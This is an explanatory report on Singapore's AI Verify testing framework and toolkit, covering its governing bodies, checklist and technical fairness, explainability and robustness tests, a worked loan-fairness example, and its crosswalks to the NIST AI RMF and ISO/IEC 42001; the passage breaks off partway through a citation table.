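# Singapore's AI Verify testing framework, its mappings to international AI standards, and their uptake

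## Singapore's AI testing bodies and the standards they map to

AI Verify is a voluntary framework and software toolkit that lets organisations test and document how responsibly they build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Singapore's government launched it in May 2022. It combines software that measures how a model behaves with a checklist of governance practices, which companies answer with documents. Singapore has since published tables linking AI Verify to two better-known documents, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It has also issued testing guides, begun to accredit testing firms and proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. In 2025 it hosted the conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety.

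AI Verify is voluntary, and Singapore, with about six million people, is too small a market to make foreign firms adopt its methods. The question is therefore whether anyone other than AI Verify's makers relies on it. Answering that requires knowing who the makers are and which documents they have mapped their work to.

### The institutions

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the government agency that promotes Singapore's digital industry and regulates telecoms and media. It developed AI Verify with the Personal Data Protection Commission, which enforces the country's data protection law, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The commission is part of IMDA.

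In June 2023 IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary, to look after the tools. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* says the agency did this because testing technology was immature and it wanted open-source developers around the world to help improve it. The Foundation's tasks were to build a community around the tools, provide a "neutral platform" for collaboration and promote testing. Seven premier members set its early direction: Google, Microsoft, IBM, Red Hat, Salesforce, the AI company Aicadium and IMDA. The word "neutral" overstates the Foundation's independence, since IMDA is its parent agency, wrote the tool and is also a premier member.

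Roughly, IMDA now writes the guidance and the Foundation runs the programmes around it. On 14 October 2026, for example, IMDA announced a guide to testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and the Foundation launched a programme that accredits testing firms (Nadzri, 2026, *No single safeguard is sufficient*).

Enterprise Singapore (EnterpriseSG) is a business development agency and the national standards body, so it represents the country at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It leads Singapore's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 and the related accreditation programme. In April 2026, EnterpriseSG and IMDA brought the plenary meeting of SC 42 to Singapore. SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), writes international AI standards. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected to attend,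 according to EnterpriseSG's joint release with IMDA, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

The Singapore AI Safety Institute is a new title for an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). IMDA's *Trust Tech* dates the centre's launch to 1 June 2022. The centre's $50 million grant dates from October 2022. The centre became the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).

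The Singapore AI Safety Institute now does research, which its *About Us* page lists as tests of whether models stay safe across languages and cultures, tests of agents, and studies of social effects such as emotional dependency on AI. It does much of the testing with foreign counterparts. It worked with South Korea's institute to study how agents leak data during routine tasks, and with Canada's to check whether language models that grade other models' answers are consistent across languages. IMDA remains the overall agency, responsible for policy and dealings with other governments.

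All of these bodies except EnterpriseSG are either IMDA or attached to it. So when the institute runs its tests on Moonshot, the open-source evaluation tool that came out of IMDA and the Foundation, that does not count as uptake by an outside party.

### The voluntary approach

Singapore's approach goes back to the Model AI Governance Framework, released in January 2019 as advice for private companies that deploy AI. Its two principles are that AI-assisted decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put human well-being first. For example, a company decides how closely a person should supervise a system by plotting the likelihood of harm against its severity. Singapore has since issued further guidance, including a second edition with a self-assessment checklist in January 2020, AI Verify in 2022, and later versions of the framework for generative AI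 and, in January 2026, for agents.

*AI Verify*, a 2023 analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US-based policy group, attributes Singapore's light regulation of AI to economic strategy, saying the government wants AI investment and fears that heavy rules would drive it away. The official explanation is more technical. Asked how it would audit models against the Model Framework, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied on 25 February 2026 that testing standards were still developing and that it offered guidelines and tools such as AI Verify in the meantime.

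Members of parliament repeatedly asked MDDI about binding rules for AI. When one asked what would turn the agent framework into enforceable rules, MDDI's reply of 6 May 2026 named no trigger. MDDI gave its fullest answer on 7 July 2026, saying that the need for regulation depends on how a company deploys the technology, what harm may follow and whether existing measures deal with it. It also pointed to general laws that cover AI, such as the coming Workplace Fairness Act for employers who use AI tools. In August 2026, MDDI answered a question about mandatory requirements for high-consequence uses by referring to its July answer. On 8 September 2026, it called IMDA's new transparency guidelines for chatbots a "voluntary baseline".

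None of these replies mentions a general duty to test AI, and Singapore almost certainly had none in late 2026. Rules for particular products, such as medical devices or self-driving vehicles, are separate and may require testing. The lack of a general duty could change, as Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 6 October 2026).

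Financial institutions come closest to having a duty to test their AI. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle in October 2028, according to the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert (*Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Fintech News Singapore reported that the November 2025 draft included "evaluation and testing" among the life cycle controls. If the final text does too, MAS will expect financial institutions to test their AI from October 2028.

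The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach* explains that breaching MAS guidelines in general is not a crime and brings no civil penalty. But MAS considers how well an institution follows its guidelines when assessing the institution's risk, and it can order further measures.

### The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and crosswalks

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It is voluntary too, and it groups 72 desired outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. For example, a lender with a model that scores loan applicants would decide under Govern who may approve the model and who is accountable for it. Under Map, staff would record the model's purpose, whom it affects and what could go wrong, such as rejecting creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group. Under Measure, they would test for this by comparing error rates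 between groups. Under Manage, they would decide whether to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and plan for its failures. NIST sets no pass marks and issues no certificates. In 2024 it added a Generative AI Profile, which suggests actions for systems that produce text, images and other content.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, differs in that organisations can be certified against it. It is a management-system standard, like the ISO standards for quality and information security, and has two main parts.

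Every certified organisation must meet the requirements, which are in clauses 4 to 10. It must define which AI activities are in scope and who has a stake in them (clause 4), get top management to adopt a policy and assign responsibilities (5), and assess risks and set objectives (6). It must then provide staff, skills and documentation (7), carry out its plans and repeat its risk and impact assessments (8), audit itself and review the results (9), and correct what went wrong (10).

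Annex A is a reference list of 38 controls (specific safeguards) on matters such as data quality, information for users and dealings with suppliers. The organisation selects the controls it needs to address its risks, checks its selection against the list and justifies any omissions in writing.

The auditor certifies how an organisation manages AI, so a company could hold the certificate and still have an inaccurate model if it runs the required process for finding and correcting such faults.

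A crosswalk is a table that lists, for each item of one framework, the related items of another. Here are two lines from an invented one:

| Framework A | Related items in framework B |
|---|---|
| A3. Record where the training data came from. | B7. Document data sources. B9. Confirm the right to use the data. |
| A4. Name a person who can switch the system off. | None |

A company that has done A3 can probably reuse its records for B7, but it may have done nothing about B9, because knowing where data came from is different from having permission to use it. So "related" is weaker than "equivalent", and a crosswalk shows which paperwork might be reusable but doesn't entitle anyone to have it accepted.

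### Why a small state would want compatibility

In its 2022 launch statement, the government said it aimed to improve the "interoperability" of AI governance frameworks, meaning roughly that work done for one should count towards another. IMDA was already working on this with the US Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, and Singapore was taking part in SC 42.

The Future of Privacy Forum was blunter than the launch statement about the weakness behind this. It wrote that Singapore is likely to be a "price-taker" in AI rules, a term from economics for a seller too small to move the market price, and that it does better to "take the world where it is". If Singapore wanted tests found nowhere else, a company selling the same hiring software in Singapore, the United States and Germany would compare their cost with the size of the Singapore market and might well not bother. If the tests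 also produced evidence that an American customer wants under the NIST framework, the company could use the same work in both markets. The Forum describes IMDA's aim in similar terms, as helping businesses offer AI products in several markets, with Singapore as a hub for governance and testing.

Standards committees also offer a small state influence. Each participating national body in SC 42 has one vote, whatever the size of its economy. IMDA hoped to collect practices and benchmarks from companies that tried AI Verify and contribute them to international standards, so that Singapore would have helped shape the rules it later had to follow.

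Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said in September 2026 that AI would in time need safeguards like those of civil aviation, which has thousands of standards, and that no country could tackle AI safety alone (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The comparison suits Singapore, which has a major airline but builds no airliners, and depends on rules that many countries share. In November, Jasmin Lau, another minister, told parliament that the government would "build on emerging standards" for AI agents. She added that Singapore would promote international standards and common testing tools in the region as 2027 chair of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) (Abdeen, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*).

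A less flattering explanation is that this work is mostly reputation-building. A crosswalk takes some officials' time, obliges nobody to act and puts Singapore's name next to NIST's. Teo announced AI Verify at the World Economic Forum in Davos as a world first, in a statement that also placed Singapore "at the forefront of international discourse on AI ethics". Singapore still wants to be a hub, and Galvez (2026) reported in *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* that the May 2026 strategy update presents the country as a global testing hub for industrial and agentic AI.

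Singapore has also gained a reputation for leadership in AI governance. When an adviser to the International AI Safety Report introduced Teo on a panel in February 2026, she said that Singapore had been "at the forefront of AI governance" (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026), nearly the same phrase the government used in 2022. As evidence, the adviser cited a guide for ASEAN and the Singapore Consensus, neither of which is a test that a company can run. If reputation is the goal, the programme can succeed even if no customer reads an AI Verify report.

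Singapore probably has both motives, since attracting AI companies brings in money and a reputation for testing requires some actual testing. It also accredits firms one year at a time, after technical and financial checks, which would be a lot of work if the only aim were publicity. Official statements cannot settle how much each motive matters, so the behavior of outsiders is better evidence. If compatibility works as intended, a foreign buyer, auditor or regulator should eventually accept AI Verify results instead of asking for something else.

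### Four levels of uptake

Claims that people have "adopted" AI Verify can mean very different things, so it helps to grade the evidence:

- **Membership** means that an organisation has joined or signed up. A company's name on the Foundation's member list is enough.
- **Use** means that it has run the tests or completed the checklist on a real system. A bank might publish its results for a credit-scoring model.
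- **Reliance** means that an outside party, neither the maker of the test nor the company under test, bases a decision on the result. A hospital might refuse to buy diagnostic software without an AI Verify report, or an insurer might lower a premium because of one.
- **Incorporation** means that AI Verify, or a method from it, enters a standard, a law or an official guide. An ISO standard might adopt one of its test procedures, or a foreign regulator might direct companies to the toolkit.

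These levels don't always build on one another. A standards committee can incorporate a method that hardly any company uses, and a thousand members may include nobody who has run a test. Official wording can also make it unclear which level a company has reached. The 2022 launch statement named ten companies, among them Google, Microsoft and DBS Bank, that had "tested and/or provided feedback". A company that only commented on a draft would fit that description but would not count as a user.

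## How the AI Verify framework and toolkit work

AI Verify consists of a checklist, called the AI Verify Testing Framework, and software, called the AI Verify toolkit. The checklist has covered generative AI since 2025. The toolkit also records a company's checklist answers, but it still tests only conventional models, such as those that score loan applicants or classify images.

### From a design paper to the 2025 revision

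The design goes back to *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), a short paper from the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). An MVP, or minimum viable product, has just enough features for early users to try it and comment. The commission planned 12 principles, which became 11 when repeatability and reproducibility merged. It also planned five components: a definition of each principle, criteria to meet, steps for testing them, metrics, and thresholds (acceptable values for the metrics), which were never added.

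IMDA and the commission worked out the details in consultation with Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank, Standard Chartered, Singapore Airlines, the IT firm NCS together with the Land Transport Authority, and two smaller AI firms, UCARE.AI and X0PA.AI. Nearly all of them build or use AI, so the organisations that would later fill in the checklist helped shape it. An advisory council also guided the work, and IMDA says the council's members include advocates of consumer interests.

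The government launched AI Verify on 25 May 2022 as a pilot covering eight of the 11 principles. Yeong, Lee and Tan, three of the officials involved, explained in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* that they had left out security and data governance because testing regimes for both were already well developed internationally. Sarah Cameron, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit*, pointed out that nobody could assess the whole toolkit without joining the pilot. That changed on 7 June 2023, when IMDA published the framework and the toolkit's code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software.

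The extension to generative AI followed on 29 May 2025, together with a table mapping the revised framework to NIST's Generative AI Profile. The full text, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, adds checks on labels for AI-generated content, on whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards, and on personal data in a model's output. It also calls for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. The checklist for conventional AI grew from 85 checks to 102, with the largest increase in accountability, from eight to 16.

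### From principle to evidence

Every check belongs to a chain that runs from a principle to an outcome, then to a process and finally to evidence. Here is the chain for the first transparency check, in slightly simplified wording:

| Element | First transparency check |
|---|---|
| Principle | Transparency: people affected by an AI system receive enough information to understand its results. |
| Outcome | Where possible, the company tells users and others about the system's purpose, limitations and risks at suitable points. |
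| Process | Design an in-house policy on communicating with consumers. |
| Evidence | The policy document. |

The company then answers Yes, No or Not Applicable. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist*, Yes means that the company has implemented the item and has documents that show this. For example, a lender would tick Yes and describe the document if it had a written communication policy; otherwise it would tick No and give its reason, and could still finish the checklist.

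The intended outcome is that people are informed, but the evidence is a policy that staff may or may not follow. Other checks under the same principle make up for some of this. One requires proof that the company told people it uses AI, and another requires proof that it told them which factors led to a decision. But a company can still answer Yes to the policy check before it has told customers anything. The words "where possible" also allow it to withhold information to protect intellectual property, safety or the integrity of the system.

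### What the checks cover

The AI Verify Foundation's current web page, *AI Verify Testing Framework*, shows 106 checks, which are almost certainly those for generative AI. The full 2025 text contains 112 checks, of which 94 apply to all AI, ten only to generative AI and eight only to conventional AI. A generative system such as a chatbot therefore has 104 checks, and a conventional one such as a credit-scoring model has 102. The web page matches the generative AI list on seven of the 11 principles. These include safety and fairness, where the two lists differ most. Safety has 17 checks for generative AI and 11 for conventional AI, while fairness has six and ten.

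| Principle | Web page | 2025 text, generative AI | 2025 text, conventional AI | Earlier checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15 | 13 | 12 | 8 |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Safety | 17 | 17 | 11 | 9 |
| Security | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Robustness | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Data governance | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 14 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
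| Human agency and oversight | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **106** | **104** | **102** | **85** |

The remaining differences probably come from splitting some checks or filing them under another principle. Similarly, reproducibility fell from 15 checks to 12 for conventional AI because items on data quality, data origin and continuous monitoring moved elsewhere.

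By the web page's figures, 60 of the 106 checks cover safety, transparency, security and accountability, and one covers explainability. Under that check, a company should prefer models that can better explain their output. The framework's examples are decision trees and models with open weights, whose internal numbers developers can inspect. If the company chooses a less explainable model, it should write down its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. It should also try explanation techniques, but the only evidence for the check is the written considerations. A company that builds its product on a closed model could therefore answer Yes by documenting those considerations.

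There is a decent reason for requiring so little of large generative models. The second check for conventional models requires a tool that measures how much each input contributes to the output, and no equally dependable tool exists for large generative models. The 2025 text acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain why a black-box model generated a particular output, and it describes mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, as "still nascent".

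The number of checks is also a poor guide to what the makers consider important, since the framework assigns no weights or scores. Adding up the Yes answers would count every check equally, even though two of the robustness checks require the same evidence, a document that records the system's intended uses, risks and limitations, while a single accountability check covers acceptable uses, users' expectations, ways for people to seek redress, records of violations and regular reviews of the company's AI policy.

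Only five of the 112 checks are technical tests, which measure how the system behaves. Three apply to conventional models and three to generative models, with the robustness test applying to both. The other 107 checks rely on documents, some of which record tests the company ran itself.

The toolkit has not been updated to match the revised list of checks. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the documentation for the current toolkit, still refers to the earlier list of 85. The Foundation has a separate program for the revised list, but it covers only generative AI, so a bank that wants to apply the revised checks to an ordinary credit model has to work from a PDF or a spreadsheet.

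### The technical tests

The toolkit tests supervised-learning models, which learn from past cases with known answers, such as old loans and whether each borrower repaid. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) lists models that choose between two classes, such as repay and default, or among several, and regression models, which predict a number. The data can be tables or images. The Foundation offers another tool, Moonshot, for generative AI.

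All the tests treat the model as a black box, meaning the software feeds it test cases and examines its outputs. The user supplies the model, the test cases and, for tests that measure errors, the correct answers (the "ground truth"). The toolkit runs on the company's own computers, so the company doesn't have to share its model or its customers' data with anyone.

**Fairness.** The company picks a sensitive feature, such as gender, and the toolkit compares the model's error rates across the groups. The documentation lists eight measures, and a decision tree helps the company choose among them. Only four are distinct, because the eight form complementary pairs. For example, a model that approves 90% of creditworthy applicants rejects the other 10%, so comparing groups on either figure gives a gap of the same size.

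**Explainability.** The main test uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory, which divide the credit for a joint result among its contributors, in this case the model's inputs. For example, a model might put the average applicant's risk of default at 20%. For one applicant, adding only income lowers the estimate to 14%, adding only loan size raises it to 26%, and adding both lowers it to 16%.

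Income's contribution depends on the order in which the inputs are added. It lowers the estimate by 6 points if added first (from 20% to 14%) and by 10 if added second (from 26% to 16%), so its Shapley value is the average, −8. Loan size raises the estimate by 6 points if added first and by 2 if added second, so its value is +4. The two values sum to −4, the change from 20% to 16%. Eight inputs can be added in 40,320 orders, so software usually estimates the values.

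The toolkit has two other methods for tabular data. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. Accumulated local effects adds up the changes in prediction over many small steps in that input.

The **robustness** test compares the model's accuracy on original and altered cases. For tables, the toolkit uses a boundary attack, which starts with an altered case that the model gets wrong and moves it closer to the original for as long as the model keeps getting it wrong. The result shows how easily small, deliberate changes can fool the model, which may differ from how well it handles ordinary typing errors. For images, the toolkit applies corruptions such as blur.

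Each test is a plug-in, a separate package that works with the rest of the toolkit. The Foundation's account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, holds 13 packages (PyPI's *aiverify-foundation*). A developer can install only the SHAP package, and other firms can write their own plug-ins. Much of the testing code existed before AI Verify. The Future of Privacy Forum lists SHAP, the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit, AIF360 and Fairlearn among the open-source libraries in the first version. Singapore mainly brought these tests, a governance checklist and a report together in one place.

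### The report

AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that users first lay out the report pages they want, such as a page with a bar chart of fairness results. The toolkit then collects only the inputs those pages need. This lets a company produce a two-page summary for its board, but also makes it easy to leave out an unfavourable result. The Foundation offers a standard template with all three tests and all 85 checks, and it counts only unmodified reports produced in accordance with the framework as AI Verify reports. A customer who receives a customised report would have to compare it with the template to find out what is missing.

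AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a dummy version of the standard report, covering an imaginary company's model for predicting loan defaults. The checklist takes up most of its 71 pages. The company answered Yes to 32 checks, No to 29 and Not Applicable to 24, and still received a complete report.

The front summary also shows "3 / 3" for tests successfully run, which means only that the software finished. The results are bad. The model's accuracy was 50% on the original data, no better than tossing a coin, and about 26% on the altered data. The report describes the drop as large and suggests ways to make the model more robust, but it gives no cutoff for "large" and doesn't comment on the 50%.

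The explainability page has a similar gap. Gender and race both rank in the middle of the model's eight inputs, which many lenders and regulators would find alarming. The page's advice covers how much of the ranking the company should share with stakeholders, and whether to group the inputs into broader categories if it would rather keep them private. The data are invented, so they aren't evidence about any real company. But the Foundation chose this example to show what its report looks like, and the example leaves much of the interpretation to the reader.

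### A loan example

An invented lender shows what the fairness figures can and can't settle. It tests its model on 300 past applicants from two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Creditworthy applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Approved applicants | 120 | 45 |
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 90 | 40 |

Three common measures come out as follows:

- **Approval gap:** 120/200 − 45/100 = 60% − 45% = 15 percentage points.
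- **Approval ratio:** 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75.
- **Equal-opportunity gap:** 90/100 − 40/50 = 90% − 80% = 10 percentage points.

The equal-opportunity gap covers only creditworthy applicants. The model rejects 20% of them in group B and 10% in group A. A difference in creditworthiness can't explain the approval gap either, because half of each group is creditworthy.

The toolkit can report the equal-opportunity figure as "True Positive Rate Parity", or as "True Negative Rate Parity" if the lender's model is set up to predict default, as in the dummy report. The eight documented measures do not include the approval gap or ratio, so the lender may need another tool or plug-in to calculate "Disparate Impact", which usually compares approval rates. The 2025 framework lists "Disparate Impact" among the measures a company might consider.

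The size of the gap between groups depends on the measure. Among applicants the model approved, 75% in group A and 89% in group B were creditworthy, a gap of 14 points. Among those it rejected, 87.5% in group A and 82% in group B were rightly rejected, a gap of about 6 points. Among applicants who were not creditworthy, the model approved 30% in group A and 10% in group B, a gap of 20 points. The lender could truthfully report a gap of 6, 10, 14 or 20 points from the same 300 decisions. The framework lets the system's owner choose which measures to use. The owner should document how it chose them but doesn't have to report the others.

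AI Verify sets no pass mark for any of the gaps the lender might report. The dummy report gives gaps between genders of up to 0.04 and notes that the ideal is close to zero. It then recommends no further action if the gap is "considered negligible and acceptable by the Company". The report would therefore recommend nothing further if the lender decided that 10 points was acceptable, but would otherwise suggest looking for bias in the data, reviewing the model or correcting its outputs.

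The figure is harder to use because the dummy report gives no margins of error and the sample of 150 creditworthy applicants is small. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap of 10 points or more would appear by chance about one time in ten. The example also assumes the lender knows who was creditworthy. Real lenders rarely find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid, so their test data may leave out the applicants an unfair model harms.

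### Self-assessment without thresholds

One objection is that the company controls nearly all of the process. It chooses the model, the test data, the sensitive feature and the measure, decides what result is acceptable, and answers the checklist about itself. A careless company could produce a report as complete as a careful company's, and a reader without technical knowledge might not see the difference.

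Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that few evaluation resources cover both how people build and deploy a system and what results it produces, and that few present evidence that they work in practice. AI Verify covers both process and results, but has far more on process. Its documentation explains how to complete the checks but includes no measurements of whether models become fairer or safer when companies do so.

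Singapore's officials acknowledged AI Verify's limits from the start. The 2021 design paper said that industry and regulatory thresholds "often do not exist" because AI was new and changing quickly. At the launch, the Ministry of Communications and Information said that AI Verify did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system was safe or free from bias. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a government post on the OECD's AI website, called voluntary self-assessment "a start" and said that independent testers and certification bodies would be needed later. Self-testing also made it easier to recruit companies, which were unlikely to join a pilot that required them to hand over their models.

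This was a good reply in 2022. An error rate that is acceptable in a system that recommends films would be reckless in one that screens for cancer, so a single number for both would have been arbitrary. Setting a pass mark too early can also do harm, because companies may aim for it and stop there. The makers also planned to fill the gap. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches AI Verify to promote transparency and invites organisations to pilot* lists starting to build an industry consensus on metrics and thresholds among the pilot's aims.

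But that reply wasn't quite complete, because some thresholds did exist. The US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978, treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact in hiring. Our lender's approval ratio of 0.75 would be below that threshold. The rule is crude and was written for jobs, not loans, but it shows that a rough threshold can help decide which cases deserve a closer look.

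The design paper promised "meaningful and context-specific metrics and thresholds", but the 2025 revision, published almost four years later, contains none. The revision also loosened an existing check. The earlier checklist called for companies to run a model several times on the same input and set a statistical limit on how far the results should differ, which was 1.96 standard deviations for normally distributed data. The revised check requires only that the output fall within limits the system's owner accepts. This makes sense for generative models, which word their answers differently each time, but the looser check also applies to conventional models.

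AI Verify lacks some simpler safeguards, and immature standards don't explain that either. It could require every lender to report the same few fairness measures, write down the largest acceptable gap before seeing the results, and print margins of error. These requirements don't depend on an agreed pass mark, and they would make it much harder for a company to pick the most flattering figure. Singapore's proposed ISO standard for testing generative AI, which EnterpriseSG describes as building on the toolkit, may help with part of the problem, since it aims to make results reproducible and comparable.

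The Foundation lists external auditors among the framework's intended users. An auditor could address most of the worry about self-assessment by inspecting the policy documents, questioning the Not Applicable answers and rerunning the tests on different data. But AI Verify sets no thresholds, so an auditor who confirmed the lender's 10-point gap would still have nothing in the framework to judge it by.

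A completed report is therefore fair evidence that a company has examined its system and kept records, but weak evidence that the system is good. It is most useful to a buyer or regulator that has already decided which results it will accept. For example, a bank that refuses any credit model with an equal-opportunity gap above 5 points could ask a supplier for that figure, have someone check it, and reject the model if the gap exceeds the limit.

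## The two mappings to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The first crosswalk, from October 2023, maps the original AI Verify checklist to NIST's AI RMF. The second, from May 2025, maps the revised checklist to NIST's Generative AI Profile.

### How IMDA and NIST made the 2023 table

IMDA and NIST worked together under the Singapore–US Partnership for Growth and Innovation, a cooperation programme between Singapore's trade ministry and the US Department of Commerce. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk* traces the work to 2022, when IMDA had just released AI Verify and NIST was organising public working groups for the AI RMF. The agencies then compared the two documents at the level of individual checks. IMDA called the result a step towards harmonising AI governance frameworks, which would reduce companies' costs of meeting several sets of requirements.

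The table, NIST (2023), takes up three pages. The left column lists the 19 categories into which NIST groups the AI RMF's 72 outcomes. The right column gives the related AI Verify checks by number only.

The table is coarse, with only 19 rows. For example, the category MEASURE 2, on whether a company evaluates its systems for trustworthiness, contains 13 outcomes, and the table doesn't show which of them a given check relates to. Microsoft's crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001, also on NIST's site, is more detailed and gives each outcome its own row.

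### The row on third-party risk

GOVERN 6 calls for policies and procedures on the risks and benefits of third-party software and data, and on other supply chain issues. It matters to any company that buys its AI from someone else. The row cites nine AI Verify items, whose wording appears in full in Future of Privacy Forum's *Annex*. Here they are in shortened form, with the number of the closest item in the 2025 revision:

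| 2023 item | What it calls for | 2025 number |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency 1.1.2 | Publish a privacy policy, which could disclose the involvement of third parties | 1.4.1 |
| Reproducibility 3.13 | Assess the vendor's accuracy claim for a black-box or third-party model | 3.12 |
| Safety 4.4 | Assess whether the system might fail | 4.5 |
| Safety 4.5 | Plan for faults, for example with a duplicate system | 4.6 |
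| Data governance 8.1 | Ensure data quality over time | 8.1 |
| Data governance 8.2 | Know where the data came from and how it has moved | 8.2 |
| Data governance 8.3 | Comply with regulations or industry standards on data | 8.3 |
| Data governance 8.4 | Ensure the team is competent in data governance | 8.4 |
| Accountability 9.5 | Assess the suitability and limits of third-party black-box models | 9.9 |

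Only two of the nine, 3.13 and 9.5, are mainly about third parties. Another mentions third parties as something a privacy policy could include. The other six describe good practice for any AI system.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that reads X-rays. Under 3.13, it would test the model on its own scans to check the accuracy the vendor advertised. Under 9.5, it would assess whether the model suits its patients, and under 4.5, it might arrange for radiologists to read every scan if the model stopped working. An American partner asking about GOVERN 6 would want to see records of all three steps.

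But GOVERN 6 is about how an organisation deals with suppliers in general, and most of the checks are about a particular system, so the hospital could do everything in the row for this model and still have no policy for the next one it buys. One of the two outcomes within GOVERN 6 also covers the risk of infringing a third party's intellectual property, which none of the nine items mentions.

### Overlapping rows and missing tests

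Each row cites several checks, and the same check can appear in several rows. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of Accountability 9.1.1, on adapting management structures, which appears under both GOVERN 4 and GOVERN 5. It attributes the overlap to the two frameworks' different purposes, since the AI RMF is for managing risk and AI Verify is for testing a system and the practices around it.

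That is a fair explanation, but repeating the same checks makes the overlap look bigger than it is. Safety 4.3, a process for monitoring risks continuously, appears in 11 of the 19 rows. The row for GOVERN 4, on whether teams have a culture of considering and communicating risk, lists every outcome under safety and fairness. According to the Forum, a reference to a whole group means that all the checks in it are relevant, which gives a company little help in deciding where to start on GOVERN 4.

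IMDA and NIST did not map AI Verify's technical tests. The Forum says this is because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit for them to correspond to. That reasoning seems too strict, because a test can be related to an outcome even though they are different kinds of thing. The Forum also points out that NIST's suggested actions for MEASURE 2.11 include comparing groups by "equal opportunity difference", the measure on which the invented lender in the previous section had a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender could offer that figure as evidence under MEASURE 2.11 even though the table doesn't include the test.

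### The twelfth heading

AI Verify has 11 principles, but the 2023 table cites a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", with items 12.1 to 12.6. The checklist contained no such items at the time, and Future of Privacy Forum marks all six as "In development". AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which maps AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, cites a 12.7, so there was at least one more item by June 2024. The 2025 revision has no twelfth heading.

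IMDA's announcement of the 2023 table doesn't explain the heading, but IMDA very probably added it to close gaps with the AI RMF. The table cites each of the six items in exactly one row. For each of those rows, the 2025 checklist contains text that repeats an AI RMF outcome almost word for word:

| 2023 item | Row that cites it | AI RMF outcome with matching wording | 2025 AI Verify outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
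| 12.1 | GOVERN 1 | 1.6: keep an inventory of AI systems | 9.12 |
| 12.2 | MAP 1 | 1.1: understand purposes, laws and settings | 9.2 |
| 12.3 | MAP 2 | 2.3: document scientific integrity and testing | 4.10 |
| 12.4 | MAP 5 | 5.2: gather and use regular feedback | 9.10 |
| 12.5 | MEASURE 3 | 3.2: track risks that are hard to measure | 4.7 |
| 12.6 | MANAGE 2 | 2.1: consider resources and non-AI alternatives | 9.11 |

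The pairing is an inference from the wording, but the 2024 ISO table supports it. That table links 12.1 to ISO's controls on data, tooling, computing and human resources, and the new outcome 9.12 lists the same four resources. The most likely explanation is that the comparison revealed six things NIST covered and AI Verify didn't, and IMDA put them under a temporary heading before moving them under the existing principles.

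The mapping exercise changed AI Verify, but there is no sign that the AI RMF changed in return. On the four levels of uptake, this is incorporation, but of American text into Singapore's framework. It fits the Future of Privacy Forum's description of Singapore as a "price-taker".

### The 2025 table

The second table, NIST (2025), is much more detailed. Its rows are the individual actions in the Generative AI Profile, each with a code. GV-6.1-004, for example, is the fourth action under outcome GOVERN 6.1. The table has 212 actions, with no gaps in the numbering, and links each to at least one AI Verify check. It cites a single check for 160 of the actions and never more than four.

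The actions fall under 49 of the AI RMF's 72 outcomes, because the Profile suggests nothing for the rest. Altogether the table makes 274 citations, spread very unevenly over AI Verify's principles:

| Principle | Citations | Checks cited at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 99 | 13 of 17 |
| Accountability | 69 | 9 of 16 |
| Data governance | 35 | 6 of 6 |
| Security | 31 | 13 of 14 |
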